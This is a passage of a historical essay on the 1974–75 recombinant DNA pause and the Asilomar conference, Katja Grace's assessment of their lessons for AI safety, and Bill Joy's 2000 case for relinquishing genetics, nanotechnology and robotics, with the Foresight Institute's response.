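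### What the Berg letter asked scientists to defer

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. David Baltimore and Richard Roblin were ready to call for a halt to a wide range of experiments. Others felt that even a recommendation would infringe on scientists' right to choose their own work. The committee settled on a narrower proposal and published it in July with four more signatories.

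*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, usually called the Berg letter, names two types of experiment to defer. Both involve DNA that copies itself inside a cell, such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA in a bacterium).

- **Type 1** was the making of new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. It included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
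- **Type 2** was the joining of DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, which might spread the viral genes among bacteria in people and other species.

The signatories asked colleagues to weigh experiments with ordinary animal DNA carefully, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, but they did not ask anyone to stop. Peterson explains that the committee disagreed about this group because it covered so many experiments with different degrees of hazard. All other gene splicing could continue. The signatories acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", with few data, and that colleagues might have to postpone or even abandon worthwhile work.

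Nobody had tried this before in a new field. The nearest parallel was a 1940 agreement among physicists not to publish results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the pause held everywhere, even though many scientists disliked it. The field's small size helped. The historian Matthew Cobb told the Science History Institute that the signatories could make the request because they basically knew everybody. A company that sold the necessary enzymes enclosed a printed notice with one shipment telling buyers not to use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where a laboratory leak of smallpox had killed two people in 1973, the Medical Research Council effectively banned the experiments, so compliance there was less voluntary than the letter suggests.

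### Four days at Asilomar

The conference the signatories had asked for met at Asilomar, on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Other counts differ slightly. Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and biological weapons.

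Participants spent much of the first two days presenting their research. When they turned to safety, some were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous in case the pause became permanent, while others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists looked careless. Berg later recalled that the debate changed when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match, an approach that gave participants an alternative to banning or allowing all the experiments.

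The precautions combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment meant rooms, equipment and working habits that keep organisms in. Sydney Brenner, a biologist at Britain's Medical Research Council, proposed biological containment, which meant breeding bacteria, viruses and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. The two barriers reinforce each other. If one organism in a thousand escapes and one in a million can survive outside, only one in a billion does both, provided that the two chances are independent.

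| Level | Examples of experiments | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary strains |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | Also mechanical pipettes, restricted access, and safety cabinets for work likely to produce aerosols | Safer strains as they become available |
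| Moderate | Using DNA from primates, or uncharacterised DNA from other warm-blooded animals | Also gloves, filters on vacuum lines, and air pressure lower than outside | Strains with less ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Some work with highly dangerous disease organisms | Also airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, and filtering or burning of exhaust air | Rigorously tested strains that can grow only in the laboratory |

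Some experiments remained off limits even in the best facilities, including certain work with toxin genes and growing potentially harmful organisms in volumes of ten litres or more. Much of the scheme also depended on safer strains that nobody had yet produced, and Cohen compared the discussion of them to waiting for the Messiah.

On the last evening, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, told the scientists that anyone injured could sue both researchers and their universities, and that the Department of Labor could regulate laboratories as workplaces. Alexander Capron, another legal scholar, told them that freedom of thought did not include a freedom to injure other people. The organisers wrote their statement overnight, and Berg thought the lawyers' talks had changed the outcome.

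They had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected to lose it, but Brenner asked for one. The participants approved the recommendations overwhelmingly. One observer never saw more than five or six hands raised against them. Cohen, who voted no, remembered only two others who did, the Nobel laureates Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Watson had signed the Berg letter seven months earlier but had since changed his mind.

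The vote probably understates the disagreement. Cohen said people with contrary views were afraid to speak, and the organisers edited the statement after the vote. Andrew Lewis, a virus researcher at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), dissented on the cautious side, writing a minority report that called for more data before any recombinant DNA work went ahead.

### From the pause to the guidelines

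The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), considers whether the "pause in certain aspects of research" should end and concludes that most of the work should go ahead with precautions. The seven-month pause had covered only two types of experiment in a small field, and its organisers had always meant it to give them time to assess the risks. It was not relinquishment, because nobody at the conference had to give up a line of knowledge for good. Even the experiments that stayed off limits were ruled out only given the knowledge and equipment of the time.

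The delay was longer for some researchers. The NIH, which paid for most of the American work, had to turn the recommendations into rules. In the summer of 1975 its advisory committee approved a draft that many biologists thought was weaker than the Asilomar recommendations. Forty-eight of them signed a letter of protest, Berg also objected, and the committee tightened the draft in December. The NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976, and Peterson says experiments resumed then. Watson remembered a delay of a couple of years, but even by his account the experiments were eventually allowed.

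The NIH had no legal power to regulate, so it enforced its guidelines through its grants and relied on university committees to oversee the work. Joseph Califano, the health secretary from 1977, gave companies a further reason to comply by having the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve gene-splicing products only if their developers had followed the guidelines. The Foresight Institute later looked to the NIH guidelines as a model for nanotechnology.

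The rules soon loosened. Workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and the NIH moved experiments into lower risk categories or allowed more of them. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that after 20 years most such experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them. Scientists had carried out millions of experiments without documented harm to public health. Berg and Singer helped to organise Asilomar and had an interest in its reputation, but their account of the relaxation agrees with Peterson's. For other hazards, they recommend the same approach of starting with strict guidelines and changing them with the evidence, because it avoids both acting late and keeping rules that are no longer needed.

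A policy of loosening rules as evidence accumulates works only if people can gather the evidence safely. Genetic engineers could begin with weakened bacteria in small volumes and watch what happened. In a field where the first serious accident might be irreversible, a good safety record would be less reassuring.

### Grace's assessment for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, studied Asilomar for lessons about AI. Its researcher Katja Grace interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church and read the histories, including those by the conference's critics. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, separates several meanings of success, because the conference did well on some and badly on others.

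The effort achieved its immediate aims. Scientists observed the pause, the conference produced recommendations, and laboratories followed the guidelines. But accidental hazards from recombinant DNA turned out to be close to nonexistent, so the conference probably prevented no disaster. Grace does not conclude that the scientists were foolish. It can be reasonable to guard against an unlikely catastrophe, and experts still disagree about whether people in 1975 should have known better.

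She then asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. They would have helped somewhat, though the specially weakened *E. coli* proved hardier than its makers believed. How much they helped would have depended on the harm. Suppose that an organism escapes once a month and that safety rules halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the rules halve the problem, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay this by about a month. Containment that is good enough for ordinary accidents may therefore be almost worthless against the extreme ones that worried Joy.

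Grace is also unsure that the scientists would have stopped the field if the experiments had looked too dangerous to do at all. They did forbid a few experiments. But a significant minority believed on principle that nobody should restrict science, and many more wanted to keep outside regulators away and get back to work. Scientists also tended to see the risks in other people's experiments more readily than in their own. Pollack admitted he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake.

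The benefits that did appear were partly accidental. Biochemists new to the field had been sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth and pouring cultures down the sink, and they learned better habits from the guidelines. The open process won public trust and helped keep Congress from legislating.

Grace compared Asilomar with AI safety work on six features that might make early work on AI safety look unpromising. Asilomar shared four of them to a fair degree: the danger was new, it was complicated to assess, people could not safely learn by trial and error, and most of the measures were of little use unless the danger was real. It lacked the other two. Eminent scientists in the field led the effort, whereas AI researchers in 2015 rarely led work on AI risk. The biologists were also responding to experiments they could already do, while most AI safety work at the time concerned dangers at least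 fifteen years away. Baltimore told Grace that participants had spent little time on anything more than five years off.

Other conditions that helped in 1975 may not carry over either. One public agency supplied most of the money, the field was small, and companies had little at stake. Berg told Grace that when Congress later showed interest in banning the research, the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban. Grace cautions that this is a single data point, but it suggests that an agreement of this sort has a better chance before an industry depends on the work.

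### The anniversary and the critics

By its fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, Asilomar had a reputation as the place where scientists confronted the ethics of their work. Cobb told the Science History Institute that this image was mistaken and that most of the meeting had been "a technical, kind of boring discussion". Capron, by then in his eighties, remembered hearing almost no talk of limits among ordinary participants. Standing near the only payphone, he had heard scientists tell colleagues at home about exciting results and how soon they could get started.

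Historians mainly complain that the organisers narrowed the agenda and kept the public out. The organisers excluded weapons and human genetic engineering from the start, and commercial uses got little attention. Berg and Singer said in 1995 that this was deliberate, because time was short and the excluded applications were speculative and far off. That is a fair defence of a four-day meeting, but in 1975 the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, and the scientists who best understood the new technique had agreed not to discuss that use of it. One working group did warn about military applications and recommend banning them by treaty.

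The guest list was narrow as well. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, sent an open letter that likened the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarette manufacturing. Accounts differ on whether the organisers tried to include such critics. Peterson says they invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist and member of the group, but that he could not come. The Science History Institute reports that he was not on the original list, was invited only when Pollack gave up his place, and declined because he did not want to be the only person there who favoured stopping the work.

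A few weeks before the conference, Berg learned that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique, and he was furious. Almost nobody else at Asilomar knew about the application. Cobb thinks that if a journalist had found out, the meeting would have looked self-serving and the effort would have collapsed.

The criticism about public involvement applies more to the conference than to what followed. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in July 1975, insisted on consulting the public about the guidelines, against the wishes of some scientists. He brought ethicists, students and a judge onto an advisory committee and invited environmental groups to its meetings. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings, with a review board of mostly ordinary citizens, and then let the research proceed under stricter rules than the NIH required. Public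 involvement came late, but it did not cause the panic the scientists had feared.

Some participants still think the scientists were too cautious. Cohen, at 90, told the Science History Institute that their recommendations had come "out of thin air". Capron compared the early rules to people wiping down their groceries in the first weeks of a pandemic because they did not yet know how the disease spread.

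Berg doubted that the model would work for later disputes such as those over embryonic stem cells, where financial interests and religious convictions divide the parties. He argued in 2004 that the biologists of 1975 could compromise because they wanted the science to go forward and preferred to write the rules themselves. People who disagree about whether a field should exist do not share that incentive to compromise.

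## Joy's essay of April 2000 and its use of history

Joy asked scientists whether they should do some kinds of research at all, a harder question than the one biologists had settled at Asilomar. He argued by elimination, describing a danger, rejecting two ways of living with it and concluding that relinquishment was the only realistic course left. Such an argument fails if the list of alternatives is incomplete or if the remaining option has the same faults as the ones he rejected.

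Joy had described the danger six months earlier, in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on 2 October 1999. *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000) is the text of that talk. He warned that small groups would be able to use the new technologies, which made them harder to control than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but he asked only for a discussion of what people want to become. He did not call for giving anything up, or cite historical precedents for doing so, until the *Wired* essay.

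### Copying, knowledge and commerce

Joy argued that self-replication would make an accident or an attack larger, and that GNR would also let more people cause one. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large operations. In his view, GNR would require only knowledge, so one person or a small group could do damage on a scale that had once taken a state. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". People can copy knowledge freely, without mining or refining anything, so he saw no way to take it back once it was out.

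In 2000 this was still a forecast. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (Wild Duck Review, 2000), Joy acknowledged that genetic engineers still had to do laboratory experiments, but he expected the barrier to entry to fall and finally disappear as their work became more computational. In Salon's *Killjoy*, an interview from 10 April 2000, he said this would take 20 or 30 years at most. Moravec, speaking at a Stanford symposium on 1 April, thought an engineered disease was for the moment most likely to come from a well-funded military laboratory, according to the transcript in organism.earth's *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*. If Moravec was right, the nearest danger still came from facilities that inspectors could at least look for.

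Artificial intelligence fits this premise poorly. Joy's worries about it came largely from two passages he had been showing to friends. One was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kurzweil had quoted it in his book. Kaczynski thought people might let machines make more and more decisions, because the results were better, until they depended on the machines too much to switch them off. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in this argument. The other passage was by Moravec, who expected robot industries in a completely free market to push the price of matter, energy and space beyond what people could pay.

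Either outcome could come about without a terrorist or a laboratory accident, through a long series of choices that seem sensible at the time, so keeping dangerous knowledge away from a few individuals would not prevent it. Joy took the passages to his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy remained worried, but his essay does not really answer Hillis.

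Joy's third premise is that companies were driving the work. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but corporations, he wrote, were developing GNR almost alone, under competitive pressure and with no profit to make from publicising the dangers. Commerce did matter more than it had in 1945, but Joy overstated its role. Jackson (2000), *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages*, covered a talk that Joy gave at the headquarters of the National Science Foundation and that a Pentagon research agency co-sponsored. It reported that President Clinton had proposed $274 million for nanotechnology research in the next budget. A government that pays for research can attach conditions to the money, as the NIH had done with gene splicing.

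Joy was also inconsistent about whom he feared. He told Salon that he was not worried about commercial companies, which might be difficult but not impossible to manage, and that the unacceptable prospect was "crazy people" with the same power. But he told Walker that a megalomaniac concerned him less than a normal business venture with a disastrous and unforeseen result. The difference matters for policy because withholding information from the public may stop a lone attacker but not a company's honest mistake. Safety rules for companies may prevent the mistake without stopping the attacker.

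### Why he rejected escape and defence

Joy cited two estimates to show how much was at stake. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Joy found these estimates discouraging, particularly because they left out terrible outcomes short of extinction. He did not explain how either man reached his estimate, so both figures are best read as informed guesses.

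One proposed response was to leave Earth and colonise the galaxy with self-copying spacecraft that would travel from star to star. Joy asked who would take responsibility for those left behind, meaning most of humanity, and pointed out that the colonists might take their problems with them. These objections seem sufficient for the decades he had in mind.

Defence was a more serious alternative to relinquishment. Joy began with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had thought that local defences might let through only a few percent of missiles, but that a shield for the whole country was nonsense. Joy then turned to Drexler's proposal for an "active shield", a kind of immune system made of tiny machines that would protect living things from dangerous replicators. He objected that such a system might attack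 the living world by mistake, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. The Foresight Institute later disputed his reading of Drexler. Joy offered almost no separate argument about genetics and robotics. He asserted that these technologies were too powerful to shield against in the time available and that the side effects of trying would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

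He gave Walker a better reason, which was that the defender has to stop every virus, including unknown ones, while the attacker needs only one to get through. If a defence stops 99 percent of attacks, the chance that it stops all of 100 independent attacks is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If any single failure is fatal, that defence will probably fail. But the same calculation applies to relinquishment. If 100 laboratories each have a 99 percent chance of keeping a promise not to build a replicator, the chance that all of them keep it is also about 37 percent.

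Moravec disputed the calculation's assumption that nobody can recover from a failure. He told the Stanford audience that a new disease might do considerable damage before people reacted, but that perhaps a thousand times as many people would then work against it as had made it. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher on the same panel, wanted more research into whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders. When Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured, Merkle said he was not sure, according to *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, an account by the attendee csy on the website Slashdot.

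Joy did well in that exchange, but Merkle's uncertainty was not enough to prove his case, because his rejection of shields depends on attackers having the advantage in all three fields. Another attendee, commenting under csy's account, recalled that when Joy asked for a show of hands, about half the hall thought nanotechnology favoured attack and a third thought it favoured defence. When Merkle asked who wanted more study, over two-thirds raised their hands.

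Joy saw some role for defence. He was working on more reliable software, and he told Salon that defenders need reliability more than attackers do. A burglar can look for the one house with a broken alarm, but a homeowner needs an alarm that works. He thought such work would help as much as technology could, though he did not think technology could solve the problem.

### The alternatives he left out

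Joy lists only three alternatives, though many policies lie between relying on a shield and giving up knowledge. He discussed two of these, strict liability and government regulation, in a footnote. David Forrest had argued in a paper on regulating nanotechnology that making developers strictly liable for any harm they caused could not work, because no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. Joy concluded that only government regulation remained, which he called "not a comforting thought". It is odd that he left the subject there, since it is hard to see who but governments could enforce the inspections he went on to propose.

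Others quickly proposed alternatives. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, told the Stanford symposium that physicists had faced similar dangers during the Manhattan Project. According to the summary in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), he favoured bodies that would regulate the work and promote discussion of it, mainly to avoid irrecoverable mistakes. Brown and Duguid, in *Don't Count Society Out*, argued that Joy had left out how society tempers the course of technologies as people develop and use them. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos preferred to wait for evidence. In extracts published by the Foresight Institute, he noted that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies that did not exist.

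Joy's point was that waiting is a poor policy if the first accident leaves no chance to recover. His omission of regulation is a stronger objection, and over the next two years he proposed several measures that amount to regulation. He suggested that companies should include the risk of catastrophe in their accounts, and that laboratories might have to insure against terrorists using their materials. These measures would let research continue at a higher cost or under tighter conditions. If they were worth trying, relinquishment was not the only realistic course.

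The more damaging objection is that Joy's description of the danger also counts against his remedy. He gave Salon seven reasons why GNR would be harder to regulate than nuclear technology:

- Progress was very fast.
- Self-replication let one person have a wide effect.
- Nobody could call back something deadly once it was loose in the environment.
- The technologies were commercial and enormously valuable.
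- Anyone with a good enough computer would have the tools.
- The products blurred the line between machines and living things.
- Nobody could foresee the results in any detail.

Most of these would make the work just as hard to stop as to regulate. On a panel with Joy at Stanford, Moravec put the possibility of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero" because they required no special materials and people could develop them on a small scale.

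Joy's best reply is that if people can't take back knowledge, they have to stop before they acquire it, and he thought the last chance to do so was close. The Manhattan Project had ended with a large and difficult final step, but he warned that the breakthrough to self-replication might come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had. This reply supports giving up knowledge that nobody yet has. Charles Piller, in the Los Angeles Times article *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, judged that genetics and robotics already had a momentum that looked inevitable, while most practical uses of nanotechnology remained unproved. On that view, of Joy's three fields, his argument applies best to nanotechnology.

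### The bomb as a lost chance

Joy used the atomic bomb as a warning about momentum. The physicists at Los Alamos had started work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered, some thought the project should perhaps stop, but Oppenheimer argued that it should continue because the new United Nations ought to know about atomic weapons. Joy found this reason a bit strange and thought the project more likely continued because the first test was so near. The physicists went ahead with that test although an early calculation had suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Joy agreed with the physicist Freeman Dyson that the United States dropped the bomb because nobody had the courage or foresight to refuse.

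Joy's essay then covers the Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan in two sentences, drawing on the historian Richard Rhodes. Rhodes thought the report's consultants had found a way to prevent a secret arms race without an armed world government. He blamed Baruch for burdening their proposal with conventional sanctions, but added that Stalin's Soviet Union would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. Joy reported both judgments, then concluded that the opportunity to avoid the arms race "was lost, and very quickly". The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 it and the United States both had hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

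The dates support Joy's claim that a race can start fast. They are weaker evidence that anyone missed a real chance to prevent one, since acting earlier or negotiating better would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Joy's argument depended on that chance having been real, because he was telling people in 2000 that they still had one and should take it sooner.

Joy also used "relinquishment" to mean two different things. He called the 1946 proposal a relinquishment of nuclear weapons work "to an international agency", which would have continued that work, but he wanted nobody to do the dangerous work in GNR. Even a successful Baruch Plan would therefore have been a precedent for international ownership and would have shown little about whether people can forgo knowledge.

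Joy took hope from the fact that, unlike in the 1940s, the United States was not at war or threatened by an implacable enemy. The pressure came instead from habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive need to know. He may have taken too much comfort from this, since the 1946 negotiations also took place in peacetime and he himself called a new arms race over GNR perhaps the greatest risk.

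### Germ weapons as the "shining example"

Joy's main source of hope in the essay was the American renunciation of biological weapons. He called it a "shining example of relinquishment" because the United States had acted alone and without preconditions. By his account, the country was safer not developing the weapons because creating them would take an enormous effort, but others could then duplicate them easily, and they might reach hostile states or terrorists.

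This explanation makes the case look very similar to GNR, perhaps more similar than it was. Nixon's stated reason was that the weapons' effects might be uncontrollable. Joy's source was a 1999 talk by the biologist Matthew Meselson, and officials may well have had both reasons. But Nixon's public reason applies to weapons of little use even to their owner, whereas Joy was asking people to give up technologies he expected to cure diseases, relieve poverty and make energy cheap.

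The precedent does show that a powerful country can stop without waiting for its rivals. But Nixon could do it by ending a programme his own government ran. In 2000 thousands of companies and universities were working on GNR, and no single decision could have stopped them all. Joy argued that countries had later written their relinquishment into the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. He did not mention that the Soviet Union had secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention.

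Piller noticed the omission at once. In the Los Angeles Times he called the 1972 convention "a thin reed on which to hang his argument", since Iraq and the former Soviet Union had ignored it and it permitted defensive research that is nearly identical to offensive research. He quoted Paul Warnke, a former director of the American arms control agency, who called arms control "an unnatural act" because it requires countries to tear down what they have built. Piller still thought treaties crucial. He also pointed out that Joy's most provocative idea was to hold back from a technology before anyone had built it, a situation for which weapons treaties are a less useful guide.

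Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons would help people build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies". He admitted that the politics looked difficult, because the Senate had recently rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. As an easier step, he suggested reducing the world's stockpile to 100 nuclear weapons, which he thought would remove the threat of extinction.

### Inspection, secrecy and conscience

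Joy conceded that controlling nuclear technology in 1945 had been a simpler problem than controlling genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). Governments could separate nuclear technology's commercial uses from its military ones reasonably well, detect tests, measure radioactivity, and keep weapons research inside national laboratories. The commercial and military uses of GNR were harder to separate, and given its market value, he found it hard to imagine governments confining it to their own laboratories.

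If anything, Joy was too generous to the nuclear case. The consultants of 1946 had found inspection unworkable for nuclear weapons and proposed controlling uranium instead. Joy's own premise about knowledge implies that GNR has no equivalent of uranium. Nuclear weapons therefore offered better prospects for verification than GNR, yet the parties still failed to agree.

Joy still proposed inspection as the remedy. He called for a verification system like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. He thought verification was difficult but solvable, partly because experts had already done much relevant work on the Biological Weapons Convention and other treaties. The convention itself had no provisions for verification, so he could draw on proposals but not on a working system. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does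 have inspectors, would have been a better model.

Joy acknowledged that inspectors would need to see what companies regard as trade secrets, and that verification would conflict with personal privacy and freedom of action. He expected strong resistance. To make the openness acceptable, he suggested that governments create new forms of intellectual property protection, though he did not describe them. These would let a company open its files without losing the rights to their contents.

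When Salon asked how to keep dangerous products from the wrong people, Joy suggested unpublished patents. A company studying a virus in search of a cure could keep its rights without revealing how the virus works. He immediately doubted the idea, because he was not sure how anyone would enforce a secret patent, and it reminded him of Kafka and of trials in which defendants do not know the charge. The difficulty goes beyond patents, since verification requires giving inspectors information that must be kept from everyone else to protect against lone attackers. The more inspectors there are, the harder it is to keep that information secret. Joy accepted that governments would have to restrict people's actions, the information or the tools.

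Because inspectors could not be everywhere, Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, like doctors' Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even when doing so would hurt them badly. He cited Hans Bethe, a senior Manhattan Project physicist who, fifty years after Hiroshima, had called on all scientists to "cease and desist" from work on nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction. Bethe's appeal is fairly easy to follow, because people who design weapons generally know they are doing it. But a biologist studying how a virus spreads, or a programmer improving a learning algorithm, may have no way to tell whether their work is the kind they should stop.

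Joy's model for the discussion he wanted was the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957, though he thought they had begun about 15 years too late. He had raised his worries twice at Aspen Institute events and had proposed that the American Academy take them up as an extension of its work with Pugwash. Holding such discussions is the most modest part of his programme and perhaps the easiest to carry out. Dixon thought Joy mainly wanted to start a discussion, and found few practical measures beyond relinquishment.

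### The missing precedent

Joy never mentions Asilomar or the recombinant DNA pause in the *Wired* essay or its notes, which is surprising because genetics is one of the three fields he covers and he discusses the safety of genetic engineering. He did not use the precedent in his talk to the American Academy or in his interviews with Salon and Walker. Accounts of his appearances at Stanford, at the National Science Foundation and in two cathedrals do not mention it either. Most of these accounts are short summaries, so he could have referred to it in passing, but nothing in them suggests that he relied on it. The comparison with Asilomar came from people who replied to him.

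The pause would have given Joy an example of scientists holding back from research. *Fukuyama on Bill Joy's relinquishment* (Molloy, 2001) reposts an interview in which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubted that relinquishment was viable. He said it is extremely difficult to renounce science, "beginning with the scientists themselves". The biologists of 1974 are a counterexample, at least for a few months and two types of experiment. They held back in peacetime, in a field that worried Joy, and before anyone had come to harm. But the episode would also have drawn attention to an option missing from Joy's list, that of resuming the work under safety rules, as the biologists did.

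### Whether Joy wanted a ban

When the essay appeared, Joy was unsure that anyone could carry out its proposal. He told the reporter John Markoff (2000) that he doubted whether the commercial world could rein in these developments. He thought survival was possible but that it "won't come for free". Three weeks later, at Stanford, he urged restraint to "avoid the democratization of evil". csy found the speech extremely compelling but could not tell what form the restraint should take.

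In May, Joy told an audience at the National Science Foundation, "I won't work on nanotechnology." Jackson reported that Joy also suggested limiting some research because certain things were too dangerous to do. At a meeting at Carnegie Mellon University, Joy argued for limits on the information individuals can get, according to a Foresight Institute news item. Kurzweil replied there that preventing the catastrophe Joy feared would basically mean stopping all technological development and would probably require a militaristic state.

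Later in 2000, at the Pop!Tech conference, Joy appeared to retreat. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy advocates common sense, not banning research* relays a *Wired* report that some people had misinterpreted him as calling for a ban on some types of research, when he was simply calling for a return to common sense. That disclaimer is the reporter's paraphrase, and Joy's quoted words are milder, warning that people must use their reason to manage the tools that reason gave them.

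Joy's critics had some basis for saying that he had proposed a ban. In the essay he had written that certain knowledge is "too dangerous and is best forgone", and that enforcing relinquishment would require inspectors. Fukuyama's interviewer quoted a narrower version, under which people would give up "those technologies so dangerous that we judge it better if they are never available". Under either wording, some research would have to be stopped unless everyone gave it up voluntarily. Joy's disclaimer is fairer if it means that he did not want to ban whole fields, since he never proposed ending all genetics or all computing. But he had not said which work within each field should stop, so readers had to guess how much he meant.

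Joy sounded much less moderate on 14 February 2001, at a forum in Grace Cathedral, San Francisco. Scheinin (2001), in *Guiding Science*, reported that Joy suggested scientists should perhaps stop manipulating genes even if a new therapy might save a child from incurable cancer. He said he could imagine "letting someone suffer to protect the group". He again proposed an oath for scientists, suggested pricing risk into company accounts, and called for limits on free speech to stop the spread of dangerous technical knowledge. He answered critics who thought this hostile to an open society by asking what good a society was if nobody could protect it from "these kooks".

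Joy had some new evidence by then. Russian scientists had reportedly combined anthrax with a soil bacterium to make a strain that resisted vaccines, and Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice had accidentally created a disease that killed the mice. Both cases supported his fears about genetics, but not his fears about nanotechnology and robotics. James Heath, the nanotechnology researcher on the panel, told him that self-copying "nanobots" were science fiction. Manuela Veloso, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon, told him, "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory," pointing out that her work depended on the fast computers his company made.

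On 19 November 2001 Joy debated Kurzweil and others at Washington National Cathedral. An attendee's notes, *Technology and Ethics in the 21st Century* (2002), record him arguing that people could not look to technology to save them from technology, and suggesting that laboratories take out insurance. He also asked why anyone was still doing research on anthrax when vaccines already existed. This target was more specific than any he had named in the essay, but the vaccine-resistant anthrax strain he had cited in February was a reason to continue the research.

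## The Foresight Institute's answer: guidelines and safer designs in place of a ban

Drexler considered a ban on nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation*, fourteen years before Joy's essay, and decided that it would not work. The Foresight Institute still held that view in 2000. Its members took the danger seriously, but they wanted engineers to design machines that could not get out of control and democratic countries to develop the technology first.

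### Drexler on suppression and active shields

Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, reports that Drexler at first kept quiet about his idea because he feared where it might lead, but spoke up when he realised that other people could have the same idea. He later learned that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier. Drexler concluded that the technology was coming anyway and that the responsible course was to steer it.

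*Engines of Creation* applies similar reasoning to governments. A country that suppressed the research at home would leave it to other countries. A worldwide treaty would need verification, and Drexler doubted that anyone could verify work that fits into small laboratories and looks like ordinary chemistry or biology. David Forrest pointed out in a 1989 paper in the Foresight Institute's archives that an advance in molecular chemistry, protein engineering, molecular biology or scanning microscopes would bring nanotechnology closer, so regulators would have to watch all of these fields. People had good reasons to pursue each of them whether or not they cared about assemblers.

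Drexler therefore looked for ways to live with the technology. One was a sealed laboratory, small enough to fit on a desk, where a researcher could build anything but only information could leave. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a 1991 chapter, explains why small machines are easy to confine. A wall one centimetre thick around a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across is like a wall several kilometres thick around a person, and a spark of static electricity would incinerate the machine.

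Sealed laboratories don't protect against replicators that people build outside them. To defend against those, Drexler proposed active shields, the defensive machines that Joy later rejected. The shields would have to be in place before an attack, so it mattered a great deal who led the field.

In 2000, Joy compared a faulty shield to an immune system that attacks the body. Neil Jacobstein, who chaired Foresight's sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, took up the comparison in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006). He conceded that skilled attackers might reprogram a shield to attack itself, but argued that the human immune system has the same weakness and is still worth having. He therefore recommended several independent layers of security and constant improvement, and expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each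 other like predators and prey.

This only partly answers Joy, who feared a shield that attacks everything else rather than the self-attacking shield Jacobstein considered. The comparison with the body is also less comforting than Jacobstein suggested. Autoimmune disease harms one person at a time and the species survives, but a faulty shield could damage the only biosphere there is.

Drexler also came to worry that defensive systems might work too well. Lewis (2009), in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes him as expecting advanced technology to make terrorism easy to suppress. He thought the great struggle would be "to keep this power from suppressing too much more", meaning political dissent. Joy had expected inspections under relinquishment to intrude on privacy, but a working defensive system might require surveillance at least as thorough.

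### From Monterey to the public text

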